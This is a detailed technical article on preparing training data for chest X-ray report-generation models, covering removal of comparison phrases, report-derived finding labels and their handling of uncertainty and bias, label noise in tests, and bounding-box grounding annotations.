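Deleting whole sentences also removes findings, which may be why RadTex's F1 on the CheXpert findings fell by 4.0%. But the image encoder improved slightly. A classifier trained on its output had an AUROC of 0.793 with the comparisons removed and 0.787 with them present.

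### Deleting, rewriting and what remains

An editor can try to keep the finding and remove only the comparison. Ramesh and colleagues first considered having GPT-3 rewrite all of MIMIC-CXR, at an estimated cost of $92,000. Using a small model to pick out the relevant sentences first would have cut this to $16,560. They chose a cheaper model that deletes individual words, and trained it on examples from 103 hand-edited reports. The deletions sometimes damage the grammar. One edited sentence ends "congestive heart failure vascular cephalization", which is missing "with" before "vascular".

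"Heart size is stable" is harder to handle, since it doesn't indicate whether the heart is normal. For their test set, Ramesh and colleagues told medical annotators to replace such sentences with a description of the heart's current state. Banerjee and colleagues gave GPT-4 this sentence as an example of one to delete. Deletion is safer for an editor that has neither the image nor the earlier report, but it trains the model to leave the heart out of its reports. Dataset builders might sometimes recover the missing fact from the patient's previous report, since MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus record the order of a patient's studies.

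Deletion probably affects some patients more than others. A report that contains only "No change from prior image" is removed entirely, and such reports come from patients who have repeated scans, many of them chronically or seriously ill.

GPT-4 also fails to remove many comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues had it edit 19,806 reports line by line. By a keyword count, the number of lines referring to earlier examinations fell 60%, from 58,512 to 23,169. In one case, GPT-4 removed the explicit comparison but kept the words "increased opacity".

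They then fine-tuned a model already trained on uncleaned reports. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports barely helped, but direct preference optimization worked better. This method shows the model the original and edited reports for the same image and trains it to raise the probability of the edited one relative to the original. For the last column below, a radiologist or trainee read 33 reports from each model.

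| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier examination | Reports that mention one | Reports with a major clinical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned reports only | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Then fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| Then preference training, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| Then preference training, edited lines weighted double | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
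| Then preference training, edited lines only | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

The version with the fewest invented examinations also made the most major errors, although 33 reports are too few to be sure of the size of the difference.

Cleaning worked well for RadTex and badly for Banerjee and colleagues because RadTex learned to write from the cleaned reports, whereas they tried to change a model's existing habit with text that still contained 40% of the comparisons. RadVLM falls in between. It started from a general-purpose model that probably had little of this habit to unlearn, but a commercial language model cleaned its reports (GPT-4o-mini according to the paper, GPT-4o according to the release). Deperrois and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may contain errors and that experts have not checked them.

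### Supplying the earlier scan instead

A builder can also leave the comparisons in and give the model the scans they refer to. Bannur and colleagues built MAIRA-2 this way in 2024. According to Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, the only earlier study it uses is the most recent one.

Such a model may do poorly when the earlier study is missing. When Deperrois and colleagues gave MAIRA-2 a single image, it scored 21.4 on GREEN, against 24.9 for RadVLM. But the test favored RadVLM, because they had also removed the comparisons from the reference reports.

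Kang and colleagues built a corpus from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus that includes other views, the indication, the scanning technique and earlier studies with their reports. When a patient has no earlier study, the request omits that part, so the model sees examples of both situations. They trained one version of MedGemma-4B on single images and another on the fuller examples, then tested both without any context. They used a list of 33 terms, such as "new" and "worsened", to detect invented comparisons.

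| | Trained on single images | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings sections with an invented comparison | 22.9% (611 of 2,668) | 10.7% (285 of 2,668) |
| Impressions with an invented comparison | 43.8% (1,734 of 3,955) | 25.8% (1,021 of 3,955) |

References to earlier scans became less common but did not disappear. Some of the remaining cases may have been wrongly flagged, since words like "new" and "developing" don't always refer to an earlier scan.

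Supplying all the context in both training and testing also improved accuracy. On the main test set, a clinical F1 score (out of 100) rose from 40.2 to 43.4 for findings and from 52.7 to 57.1 for impressions. When Kang and colleagues added earlier studies after all the other inputs, the score rose by only 0.3 for findings and 1.2 for impressions. Each extra image takes memory, so they used at most two earlier studies and allowed some models only two images in total.

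The main argument for this approach is that comparison is part of a radiologist's job. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, object that a model trained only on cleaned reports loses the ability to describe real change, even when given an earlier scan. Instead of changing the training, they adjust the model's internal activations as it writes, moving them away from a pattern associated with comparisons. A user can turn the adjustment off when an earlier scan is available. In BiomedGPT, it lowered an automatic score for references to the past from 0.237 to 0.189. LLaVA-Med, whose design is similar to RadVLM's, was harder to steer. Li and colleagues suspect this is because its language model receives the image only as a prefix to the text.

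*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial model that also uses earlier studies, along with the current images and clinical context, to draft reports. If users will upload only one image, cleaning the reports still makes sense, but the resulting model should not be expected to follow a disease over time.

### What radiologists leave out

Even a perfectly cleaned report is an incomplete description of the image. If the radiologist did not mention a small nodule, training pushes the model towards leaving it out too.

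Many omissions in radiology reports are deliberate, because radiologists answer the referring doctor's question and may leave out an old rib fracture when the question is about pneumonia. Kang and colleagues give the model the indication, or reason for the exam, partly so that it can choose findings the same way. Without the indication, the model has to learn from reports that include a minor finding for one patient and omit it for another, with no visible reason.

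A hospital's reporting style has a similar effect. If radiologists at one hospital mention only what is wrong, a report that omits the heart implies that it is normal, but the same omission implies very little at a hospital where radiologists list every normal structure. Radiologists also hedge. A reference impression in Kang and colleagues' corpus describes an opacity that "may represent atelectasis or pneumonitis in the appropriate clinical context". The radiologist is leaving the decision to a doctor who knows the context, but a model trained on the image alone learns the wording as a description of the image.

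Radiologists also overlook findings. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, looked for these errors in 25,104 X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. Commercial software analysed each image and compared the result with the findings it extracted from the report. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor reviewed the disagreements, and a radiologist at each hospital checked the cases that remained.

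| | General hospital | Cancer centre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 19,637 | 5,467 | 25,104 |
| Reports classified as normal | 13,646 (69.5%) | 2,768 (50.6%) | 16,414 (65.4%) |
| Disagreements between software and report | 3,942 | 1,347 | 5,289 |
| Judged relevant misses by the vendor's radiologist | 28 | 19 | 47 |
| Confirmed by the hospital's radiologist | 21 | 14 | 35 |

The confirmed misses were 25 nodules, six collapsed lungs and four consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or other material). These misses affected 0.14% of all the X-rays. At that rate, about 570 of RadVLM's 410,712 report-writing pairs would omit an important finding.

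The true number could be much higher. Topff and colleagues counted only misses that the software detected and that could affect a patient's care, and they excluded bedside X-rays, which are common in MIMIC-CXR. The vendor's radiologist averaged about three seconds per case and had no earlier scans for comparison. Topff and colleagues also cite two studies of X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. One found relevant abnormalities in 2.4% of them (103 of 4,208), and the other in 11.3% (273 of 2,407). In the emergency comparison that exposed MedVersa's invented statement, the radiologist who wrote one patient's report missed fluid on both sides of the chest.

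Most of the 5,289 disagreements were software errors or findings of no clinical importance, but vague reports caused some. Phrases such as "known extensive disease" appeared in 94 reports from a random sample of 529. The hospitals' radiologists rejected three of the 47 suspected misses because the finding was already known and had not changed. A report written for the patient's doctor can reasonably omit such a finding, but the omission makes it incomplete as a training answer for that image.

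About seven in ten reports at the general hospital are normal, compared with about half at the cancer centre. A model trained at one hospital would learn that hospital's proportion and could then write too many or too few normal reports at the other.

Builders can't find these omissions by editing the text. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) point out in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* that a report can omit a finding without contradicting itself. Their checker compares the report with an image classifier's scores for nine findings. It correctly identified whether the two agreed in 98.5% of test pairs, compared with 80.5% for a keyword-based checker. But the correct answers came from automatic labels and score thresholds, so these percentages measure how well the checkers detect disagreement, not how often reports are wrong.

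In the Dutch data, the software flagged 151 X-rays for every confirmed miss. Discarding every flagged pair would remove 21% of the corpus to eliminate errors in 0.14% of it, and would probably remove a disproportionate share of the difficult images. Having a radiologist review the flagged cases makes more sense, at least for the test set.

### Translated reports

PadChest's reports are in Spanish, so they have to be translated before they can be used to train a model to write in English. Bhosale and colleagues started with reports translated by ChatGPT and extracted the findings with another language model, OpenBioLLM-70B. This gave them about 87,000 training images and 8,000 test images. Each answer had passed through two language models after the radiologist wrote it, and either could have dropped a finding or changed its meaning.

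No published study seems to have measured how much meaning the translation loses, but some phrases could cause errors. The usual Spanish phrase for a blunted corner of the lung, often a sign of fluid, is "pinzamiento del seno costofrénico". A literal translation is "pinching of the costophrenic sinus", which an English-speaking radiologist would not write and a report labeller might not recognize. "Sin cambios" normally means "unchanged", but if it is translated as "no changes", a later editor could take it to mean that the lungs are normal. A bilingual radiologist could estimate the loss by comparing a few hundred final answers with the Spanish originals, including reports with negations, hedges and comparisons.

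## Turning reports into finding labels

Instruction corpora also use hospital reports to teach models to name abnormalities. RadVLM's corpus contains 428,939 pairs for this task, slightly more than for report writing. A report labeller had extracted labels from the Boston and Stanford reports, and Deperrois and colleagues put these labels into sentences to make the pairs.

### How a labeller reads a report

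The best-known labeller is rule-based and shares its name with the Stanford dataset. As Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) explain in *CheXpert*, it first searches the impression for phrases, from a long list compiled by radiologists, that refer to 12 abnormalities or to medical devices. It then applies grammatical rules to decide whether each mention is negative ("no evidence of pulmonary edema", which is fluid in the lungs) or uncertain ("may represent"). If no rule matches, the mention counts as positive. The labeller has to check for hedges such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" before it checks for negation, because "exclude" usually signals a negative.

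Finally, the labeller combines all mentions of the same finding into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all mentions are negative. A finding the report never mentions is left blank. The fourteenth label, "No Finding", is positive when none of the abnormalities is positive or uncertain.

Rules fail on wording that their writers did not anticipate. Given "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", the CheXpert labeller marks a fracture as present. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced the rules with BERT, a neural network that assigns one of the four labels to each finding based on the report's text. Radiologists had labelled only 1,000 Stanford reports by hand, so the researchers first trained the network on the rule-based labeller's output for about 190,000 reports,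 then on the hand-labelled reports. They also enlarged the hand-labelled set by machine-translating it into German and back.

On 687 Boston reports, CheXbert had an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert labeller and 0.805 for a radiologist. CheXbert's score varied widely by label. It was 0.928 for pneumothorax but only 0.640 for "No Finding", the label that would mark a patient as healthy for a model.

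A large language model needs no phrase list and often no special training. The builder describes the findings in a prompt and asks for output in a fixed format. This doesn't automatically beat the older tools. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, and tested it on the same 687 reports. It scored 0.901, against 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the CheXpert labeller, and the difference from CheXbert was not statistically significant. (All these scores are higher than those of Smit and colleagues, presumably because the two papers average differently.)

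### From four labels to one sentence

An invented report might read, "Small right pneumothorax. Possible atelectasis at the left base. No pleural effusion." RadVLM's rules turn it into an answer as follows.

| Finding | Text in the report | Label | In the stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | "Small right pneumothorax" | Positive | Named |
| Atelectasis | "Possible atelectasis" | Uncertain | Left out |
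| Pleural effusion | "No pleural effusion" | Negative | Left out |
| Enlarged heart | Nothing | Not mentioned | Left out |

The answer is "Yes, there is one abnormality identified: pneumothorax." The word "one" implies that every other finding on the list is absent, including the atelectasis and the enlarged heart, although the radiologist ruled out only the effusion. The corpus may also contradict itself, since a report-writing pair for the same image would still contain "possible atelectasis".

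Treating both "uncertain" and "not mentioned" as absent affects a large part of the data. Smit and colleagues counted the labels that the CheXpert labeller assigned to 190,460 Stanford reports. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows uncertain labels as a share of all positive and uncertain labels for each finding.

| Finding | Positive | Uncertain | Negative | Not mentioned | Tentative share |
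|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 2.4% | 8.4% | 1.0% | 88.2% | 77% |
| Consolidation | 6.8% | 12.8% | 10.2% | 70.2% | 65% |
| Atelectasis | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 50% |
| Enlarged heart | 12.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 80.2% | 22% |
| Edema | 26.1% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 59.4% | 19% |
| Pneumothorax | 9.3% | 1.4% | 25.0% | 64.3% | 13% |
| Pleural effusion | 40.4% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 41.4% | 11% |
| Fracture | 3.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 94.9% | 6% |

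Counting uncertain findings as absent would mark pneumonia as absent in about three quarters of the reports that describe it as present or possible. For atelectasis, the two decisions together produce 160,642 "absent" labels, but the radiologist denied the finding in only 1,018 of those reports, or 0.6%. RadVLM's figures will differ somewhat because its labels come from CheXbert.

### Which patients lose their diagnosis

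The rule for uncertain findings is most harmful when radiologists hedge more often about some patients than others. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 100 true cases of a disease, and radiologists hedge on 5 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. If the rule counts uncertain findings as absent, the corpus contains 95 positives from the first group and 80 from the second.

A model that reproduced these labels exactly would find 95% of the true cases in one group and 80% in the other. But on a test set labelled the same way, its measured sensitivity would be 100% in both groups.

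Hedging varies with image quality. In *CheXthought*, radiologists writing out their reasoning expressed uncertainty in 44.2% of texts about images of optimal quality and 84.1% of those about poorer images. The sickest patients are often imaged at the bedside, where good images are harder to get, so this rule may drop more of their diagnoses.

Labels also depend on a radiologist's personal style. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) treats "consistent with atelectasis" and "likely represents atelectasis" as equally uncertain. If a labeller marks the first as positive and the second as uncertain, two radiologists who agree about an image but phrase it differently will produce different training answers.

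Hospitals also differ in how often their labels are uncertain. Reis and colleagues report 3,518 images with atelectasis and none with uncertain atelectasis in BRAX, which comes from a São Paulo hospital where radiologists write from templates. At Stanford, the two labels are equally common. Templates may explain much of this difference, but the hand-checked sample of 1,000 BRAX reports did include hedged findings, so the labelling probably missed some hedges.

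No published study seems to give rates of uncertain labels by age for chest X-rays. The nearest evidence comes from brain scan reports in Scotland. According to *GS-BrainText* (2026), phrases such as "this may possibly be an ischaemic infarct" (a stroke caused by a blocked vessel) are more common in reports on patients under 50 than in reports on those over 70, because radiologists expect fewer strokes in younger people.

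Counting hedged findings as present can also be unfair to younger patients. Casey, Davidson and colleagues (2023) tested this on the trained labeller ALARM+ in *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*. When they counted uncertain strokes as present, its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80 for patients under 50 and from 0.90 to 0.84 for those over 70. These figures are rough because the groups contained few strokes. The pattern could reverse for chest X-rays, since older patients more often have several conditions that make an image hard to read.

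### Other ways to handle doubt and silence

Irvin and colleagues compared five treatments of uncertain labels by training image classifiers with each one. They tested the classifiers on 200 Stanford studies against the majority opinion of three radiologists who had looked at the images. The table shows the AUROC.

| Treatment of uncertain labels | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Edema | Pleural effusion |
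|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them in training | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Count as absent | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Count as present | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Replace with a first model's estimate | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Keep as a third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

RadVLM counts uncertain labels as absent, but for atelectasis, counting them as present was significantly better. For an enlarged heart, treating uncertain labels as a third class was significantly better than ignoring them. For the other three findings, the best and worst ways of handling uncertain labels did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with only 200 studies.

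The way radiologists word their reports explains some of this. "Possible atelectasis" often means that atelectasis is the most likely explanation. The common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation" makes both findings uncertain, but the radiologists who reviewed the images often settled on atelectasis. Many uncertain labels for the heart come from comparisons like "stable cardiac contours", which express no doubt. Using one rule for uncertain labels across all findings therefore makes little sense.

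A model that answers in text can keep a report's hedge instead of reducing it to yes or no. For example, the stored answer could be "Pneumothorax. Atelectasis is possible." Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, assign each finding a probability based on an expert-validated ranking of common hedging phrases. That probability describes only the strength of the wording. Finding out how many patients with "possible atelectasis" actually have it requires looking at the images.

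Keeping the hedges also doesn't guarantee that a model will use them as radiologists do. *UR$^{2}$-MLLM* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to write reports used "suggestive of" 2.17 times per thousand words, compared with 0.49 in the original MIMIC-CXR reports.

Unmentioned findings are harder to handle. A builder could create answers only for findings that the report mentions, but then the Stanford reports would supply 29,818 positive examples of atelectasis and only 1,018 negative ones. A model trained on them would learn to answer yes almost every time. The same approach would work well for pneumothorax, because radiologists ruled it out in 47,566 reports. For atelectasis, the builder could take negative examples from reports that describe the lungs as clear, but this would leave out the difficult images in which something else is wrong.

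### How often labellers make mistakes

*Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared four labellers with three radiologists who labelled the same reports. It measured accuracy as the share of labels that were correct. The test used 3,665 reports from Indiana and 692 from Boston. The Boston reports were chosen to balance age, sex, and race and ethnicity.

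| Labeller | Method | Accuracy, Indiana | Accuracy, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Rules | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| RadReportAnnotator | Trained network | 82.9% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4 | Large language model | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| cTAKES | Hybrid | 84.7% | 88.7% |

These figures overstate how well the tools perform, because most findings are absent from most reports. In the Stanford data, a labeller that marked everything as absent would agree with the CheXpert labeller's output on almost four labels in five. The four tools are also hard to compare, because the Boston accuracy covers all 9,688 labels for CheXpert and cTAKES, but only 7,336 for GPT-4 and 3,114 for RadReportAnnotator.

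Labels were less accurate for older patients. CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES had their highest error rates on reports about patients over 80, averaging 15.8%. GPT-4's highest error rate was 8.3%, for patients aged 60 to 80. Newer software seems to have reduced the problem but not eliminated it.

An earlier check of a single label showed the same pattern. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had a radiologist review 1,200 Boston reports that the CheXpert labeller had marked "No Finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnicity. The radiologist, who read only the text, agreed with 64.1% of the labels. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older patients' additional illnesses make their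 reports harder for both people and software to label.

The rule for "No Finding" probably explains many of these mistakes. A report gets this label if the only abnormality it mentions is outside the list of 12, or if it just reads "No change since yesterday", however ill the patient is. In an instruction corpus, both kinds of report would teach the model to call the patient healthy.

Labellers built for adults' reports may also struggle with children's. Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, ran CheXpert, CheXbert and four commercial tools on 95,008 reports from a children's hospital. The commercial tools' accuracy ranged from 50% (Amazon) to 76% (John Snow Labs), and CheXpert and CheXbert each scored 56%. But the reference was the majority vote of the six tools, not a radiologist's reading, so a tool that was right when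 the others were wrong was marked wrong. The results show that the tools disagree a great deal about children's reports, but not which tool is best.

### The report and the image can disagree

Even a perfect labeller would miss any finding the report leaves out. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *VisualCheXbert*, using 500 Stanford studies. Five radiologists labelled the images without the reports, and another labelled the impressions without the images. When the image labels were taken as correct and unmentioned findings as absent, the report labels had an average F1 of 0.47 to 0.56 over eight findings, depending on how the uncertain labels were resolved.

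The radiologists who looked at the images found 151 enlarged hearts, but the report labels were negative for 101 of them. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. In other cases, the enlarged heart appeared in the findings but not in the impression, the only section used for labeling.

For pleural effusion, the labels mostly disagreed in the opposite direction. In 65 studies the report label was positive and the image label negative, often because the radiologist who wrote the report knew from earlier scans that a trace of fluid remained. The image readers had no earlier scans, so their labels aren't necessarily better, but they are a fairer standard for a model that is also given only one image.

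Jain and colleagues then trained a labeller, VisualCheXbert, to predict from the report what a radiologist would see in the image. They had few image labels from radiologists, so they used an image classifier's predictions as the training targets. VisualCheXbert agreed with the radiologists who read the images better than the radiologist who labelled the reports did, with an average F1 that was 0.12 to 0.21 higher. To do this, it has to add findings that the report doesn't mention but that usually accompany the ones it mentions. This helps on average, but it could label a patient as having a disease merely because similar patients have it.

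### Relabelling with newer language models

Better language models make it practical to relabel old datasets. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, did this with CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans. They used GPT-5.4 to mark 18 abnormalities as present or absent in each of 24,434 reports. Of the resulting 439,812 labels, 96.4% matched the existing ones and almost 16,000 differed.

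Radiologists read the reports for a sample of these disputes. They sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97, excluding lymph nodes and three cases in which both labels were defensible. For enlarged lymph nodes, the old and new labels agreed only 79.4% of the time, and the radiologists preferred the new label in 91 of 99 disputes. Some of the old labels had counted any mention of small lymph nodes as disease.

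Replacing every disputed label with GPT-5.4's would improve the dataset but also introduce new errors, since GPT-5.4 was wrong in about a quarter of the general disputes. On 100 randomly chosen reports, the average F1 was 93.8% for the old labels, 95.1% for GPT-5.4 and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models. The radiologists checked the labels only against the report text, so findings that the reports omitted are still missing from the labels.

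Like RadVLM's conversion, the prompt contained hidden decisions, but they were different ones. Yamagishi and colleagues told the model to mark unmentioned findings as absent and uncertain findings as present. If a builder combined these labels with RadVLM's, the same uncertain finding would be marked present in one dataset and absent in the other.

A builder can save money by using a language model only where rules fail. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who labels best?* on 2,923 CT reports about blood clots in the lungs. The combination reached an F1 of 0.99 with 85.6% fewer calls to the language model. That score is inflated because any valid entry the rules produced was used as the reference label, and radiologists corrected only the rest. The reports also followed a template, which makes them much easier to label than free text.

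### How wrong labels distort a test

Label errors can make a good model look bad, especially at finding rare diseases. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 10,000 patients in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. If 1,000 of them have the disease, a perfect model identifies exactly those 1,000. A labeller with 100% sensitivity but 90% specificity also finds all 1,000, but it marks 900 of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill too. The test set then contains 1,900 labelled cases, of which the model finds 1,000, so its measured sensitivity is 53% although its true sensitivity is 100%.

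For a perfect model, the general formula is

$$\text{measured sensitivity} = \frac{p \, s}{p \, s + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

where $p$ is the share of patients with the disease, $s$ is the labeller's sensitivity and $c$ is its specificity. With a specificity of 95%, the result is 69%. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for this case, but its results section and the arithmetic assign that figure to 90%.) When a disease is common, the labeller's missed cases matter more. If 90% of patients are ill and the labeller misses a tenth of them, a perfect model's measured specificity falls to 53%.

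The same effect can make a model appear less sensitive in one patient group than in another when it isn't. In MIMIC-CXR, according to Zhang and colleagues, 1.98% of images from White patients and 0.74% of images from Black patients have a fracture label. If those were the true rates, and the labeller found every fracture and had a specificity of 99% in both groups, a perfect model would have a measured sensitivity of 67% for White patients and 43% for Black patients. The gap arises because false labels make up a larger share of the images labelled as fractures in the group with fewer fractures, even though the labeller and the model perform identically in both groups.

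The simulation's random trials assume that the model and the labeller make mistakes independently. This is often untrue, because builders may use the same labeller for both the training and test sets, which makes the model look better than it is.

### Checking a labeller by patient group

A builder can find many of these problems before training by having radiologists check a sample of the labels. The sample should include enough patients from every group to measure accuracy for each, because labels that are 92% accurate overall can be much less accurate for patients over 80.

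1. **Write down the rules.** Decide what counts as positive for each finding, including awkward cases such as "heart size is stable". Keep uncertain, negative and unmentioned findings as separate labels.

2. **Draw a similar number of reports from every group.** Age bands should include one for patients over 80, and the sample should also cover each sex, hospital and, where the data allow it, race. Use one report per patient. With 200 reports in a group, an error rate of about 15% has a margin of roughly 5 percentage points either way.

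3. **Sample each kind of label separately.** A random 200 reports may contain only three or four fractures. Take some reports from each of the four labels, then weight the results by how common each label is. Suppose that a labeller marks a finding as present in 300 of a group's 10,000 reports and absent in 9,700. Radiologists check 100 of each and find 90 correct positives and one missed case. The estimated totals are 270 cases found and 97 missed, a sensitivity of only 74%. Since that estimate depends on a single missed case, the builder should check many more of the negatives.

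4. **Have two radiologists label the text independently.** They should not see the labeller's output, and a third should settle disagreements.

5. **Have other radiologists read some of the images without the reports.** Concentrate on uncertain and unmentioned findings. If 80% of the "possible atelectasis" cases turn out to be real, counting them as absent is the wrong rule. The share may differ between groups, so calculate it for each.

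6. **Compare missed findings and false findings separately for each group.** Overall accuracy can hide a labeller that misses disease in one group and invents it in another. Finding no errors isn't proof of perfection either. When Fink and colleagues audited 400 entries and confirmed no labelling errors, the true error rate could still have been as high as 0.75%. For a group with only 50 checked entries, the same calculation gives 6%.

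## Adding locations: boxes around anatomy and abnormalities

A label such as "pneumothorax" doesn't specify where the abnormality is. To teach a model to locate abnormalities, builders need images on which a person or a program has marked positions, usually with boxes. They turn the boxes into four kinds of grounding example.

| Kind | Example of a request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Body region | "Indicate the position of the left apical zone." | One box |
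| Abnormality | "Where is the pleural thickening?" | One or more boxes |
| Phrase from a report | "Mark the area where you observe: small left pleural effusion." | One or more boxes |
| Whole grounded report | "Write a report and mark each finding." | A report with boxes attached to its phrases |

RadVLM's corpus has the first three kinds, plus requests to find every abnormality in an image.

### From a box to text

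Datasets usually store a box as the pixel positions of its top-left and bottom-right corners. The builder divides the horizontal positions by the image's width and the vertical positions by its height. On an image 2,000 pixels wide and 2,500 high, a box from (1,140, 350) to (1,700, 750) becomes [0.57, 0.14, 0.85, 0.3]. These numbers stay correct if software later resizes the image.

Corpora don't all use the same box format. Ranjit and colleagues give the top-left corner followed by the box's width and height, so the same box would be [0.57, 0.14, 0.28, 0.16]. A builder who merges the two formats without converting them trains the model on boxes that end to the left of where they begin.

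### Who drew the boxes

| Dataset | What the boxes mark | Size | Who or what drew them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome | 29 body regions | 242,072 images | Software, with some manual correction |
| VinDr-CXR | 22 kinds of abnormality | 18,000 images, most of them normal | Three radiologists per training image |
| MS-CXR | Report phrases about eight findings | 1,158 phrases | Experts |
| PadChest-GR | Sentences from translated reports | 4,478 phrases used to train RadVLM | Radiologists |

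Wu, Agu and colleagues (2021), in *Chest ImaGenome Dataset for Clinical Reasoning*, drew boxes with software that fits an anatomical atlas to each Boston image. About 7% of the boxes were missing or too small. To repair them, the researchers checked or corrected the boxes on 1,071 images, trained a detector on those boxes and used its output instead. Clinicians also checked 1,000 images from 500 patients, accepting or correcting the automatic boxes rather than drawing new ones. This saves time but may leave small errors in place.

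Other software linked the findings in each report to these regions. On the 500 hand-checked reports, its precision and sensitivity were both 0.94, and most of its false links had left and right swapped. But an opacity linked to the right lung gets a box as large as the lung.

The boxes in *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) mark the abnormalities themselves. Seventeen radiologists shared the work. Each training image was marked independently by three of them, without clinical information. For the test images, two radiologists with more experience then reviewed the three sets of marks and settled disagreements.

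*Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (2022) introduced MS-CXR, in which one phrase can have several boxes (*Zero-Shot Medical Phrase Grounding with Off-the-shelf Diffusion Models*, 2024). PadChest-GR's makers extracted sentences from the Spanish reports and translated them, and radiologists removed poor images and drew the boxes, according to *Step-CoT* (2026). Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (*PadChest-GR*, 2024) intended the dataset for whole grounded reports, but RadVLM uses it for single phrases and conversations.

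Whole grounded reports are the hardest to produce in quantity. For *VividMed*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to make them automatically from MIMIC-CXR. A language model tagged phrases about anatomy or abnormalities, and existing image models supplied the positions. This produced 435,396 tagged phrases but only 33,114 boxes or outlines, about one for every 13 phrases, because the image models did not cover many of the things mentioned. MAIRA-2 can write grounded reports, but Luo and colleagues note that it relied on a large amount of private data annotated for the purpose.

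### Measuring the overlap of two boxes

Researchers compare boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of box 1} + \text{area of box 2} - \text{area of overlap}}$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. The usual passing threshold of 0.5 is stricter than it sounds, because two boxes of equal size that share half their area have an IoU of only 0.33.

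The pass mark is also much harsher on small lesions. Suppose a model draws a square box of the right size but places it 0.05 too far to the right and 0.05 too low. If the side is 0.4, roughly the scale of an enlarged heart, the overlap is a square of side 0.35:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{0.35^2}{2 \times 0.4^2 - 0.35^2} = \frac{0.1225}{0.1975} \approx 0.62$$

If the side is 0.1, the overlap has a side of 0.05:

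$$\text{IoU} = \frac{0.05^2}{2 \times 0.1^2 - 0.05^2} = \frac{0.0025}{0.0175} \approx 0.14$$

The first box passes and the second fails, although both are off by the same distance on the image. A square box shifted by equal amounts horizontally and vertically passes only if each shift is less than about 18% of its side, or 0.018 for the small box. A doctor looking for a nodule might still find the failed box useful.

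### What box fusion hides

Three radiologists marked each VinDr-CXR training image, so a builder has to merge up to three boxes for the same abnormality into one answer. Deperrois and colleagues used weighted box fusion, which *Weighted boxes fusion* (Solovyev and Wang, 2019) introduced for merging the outputs of several detection models. The method averages overlapping boxes and gives more weight to those with higher confidence scores. Radiologists' boxes have no such scores, so the invented example below weights all three equally. The example merges boxes with an IoU above 0.4, the matching rule used in *Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2022).

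| | Box | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | [0.60, 0.50, 0.80, 0.70] | 0.040 |
| Radiologist B | [0.62, 0.54, 0.82, 0.74] | 0.040 |
| Radiologist C | [0.58, 0.46, 0.84, 0.78] | 0.083 |
| Fused box | [0.60, 0.50, 0.82, 0.74] | 0.053 |

1. The boxes from A and B have an IoU of 0.56, so the program averages them to [0.61, 0.52, 0.81, 0.72].
2. C's box has an IoU of 0.48 with that average, so it joins the group.
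3. The program averages each coordinate over all three boxes.

Nobody drew the fused box, and it doesn't show that C marked an area twice as large as A did. If C had drawn a slightly larger box, such as [0.54, 0.42, 0.84, 0.78], the IoU would have been 0.37 and the box would have stayed separate. The image would then have two overlapping boxes, as if it showed two abnormalities.

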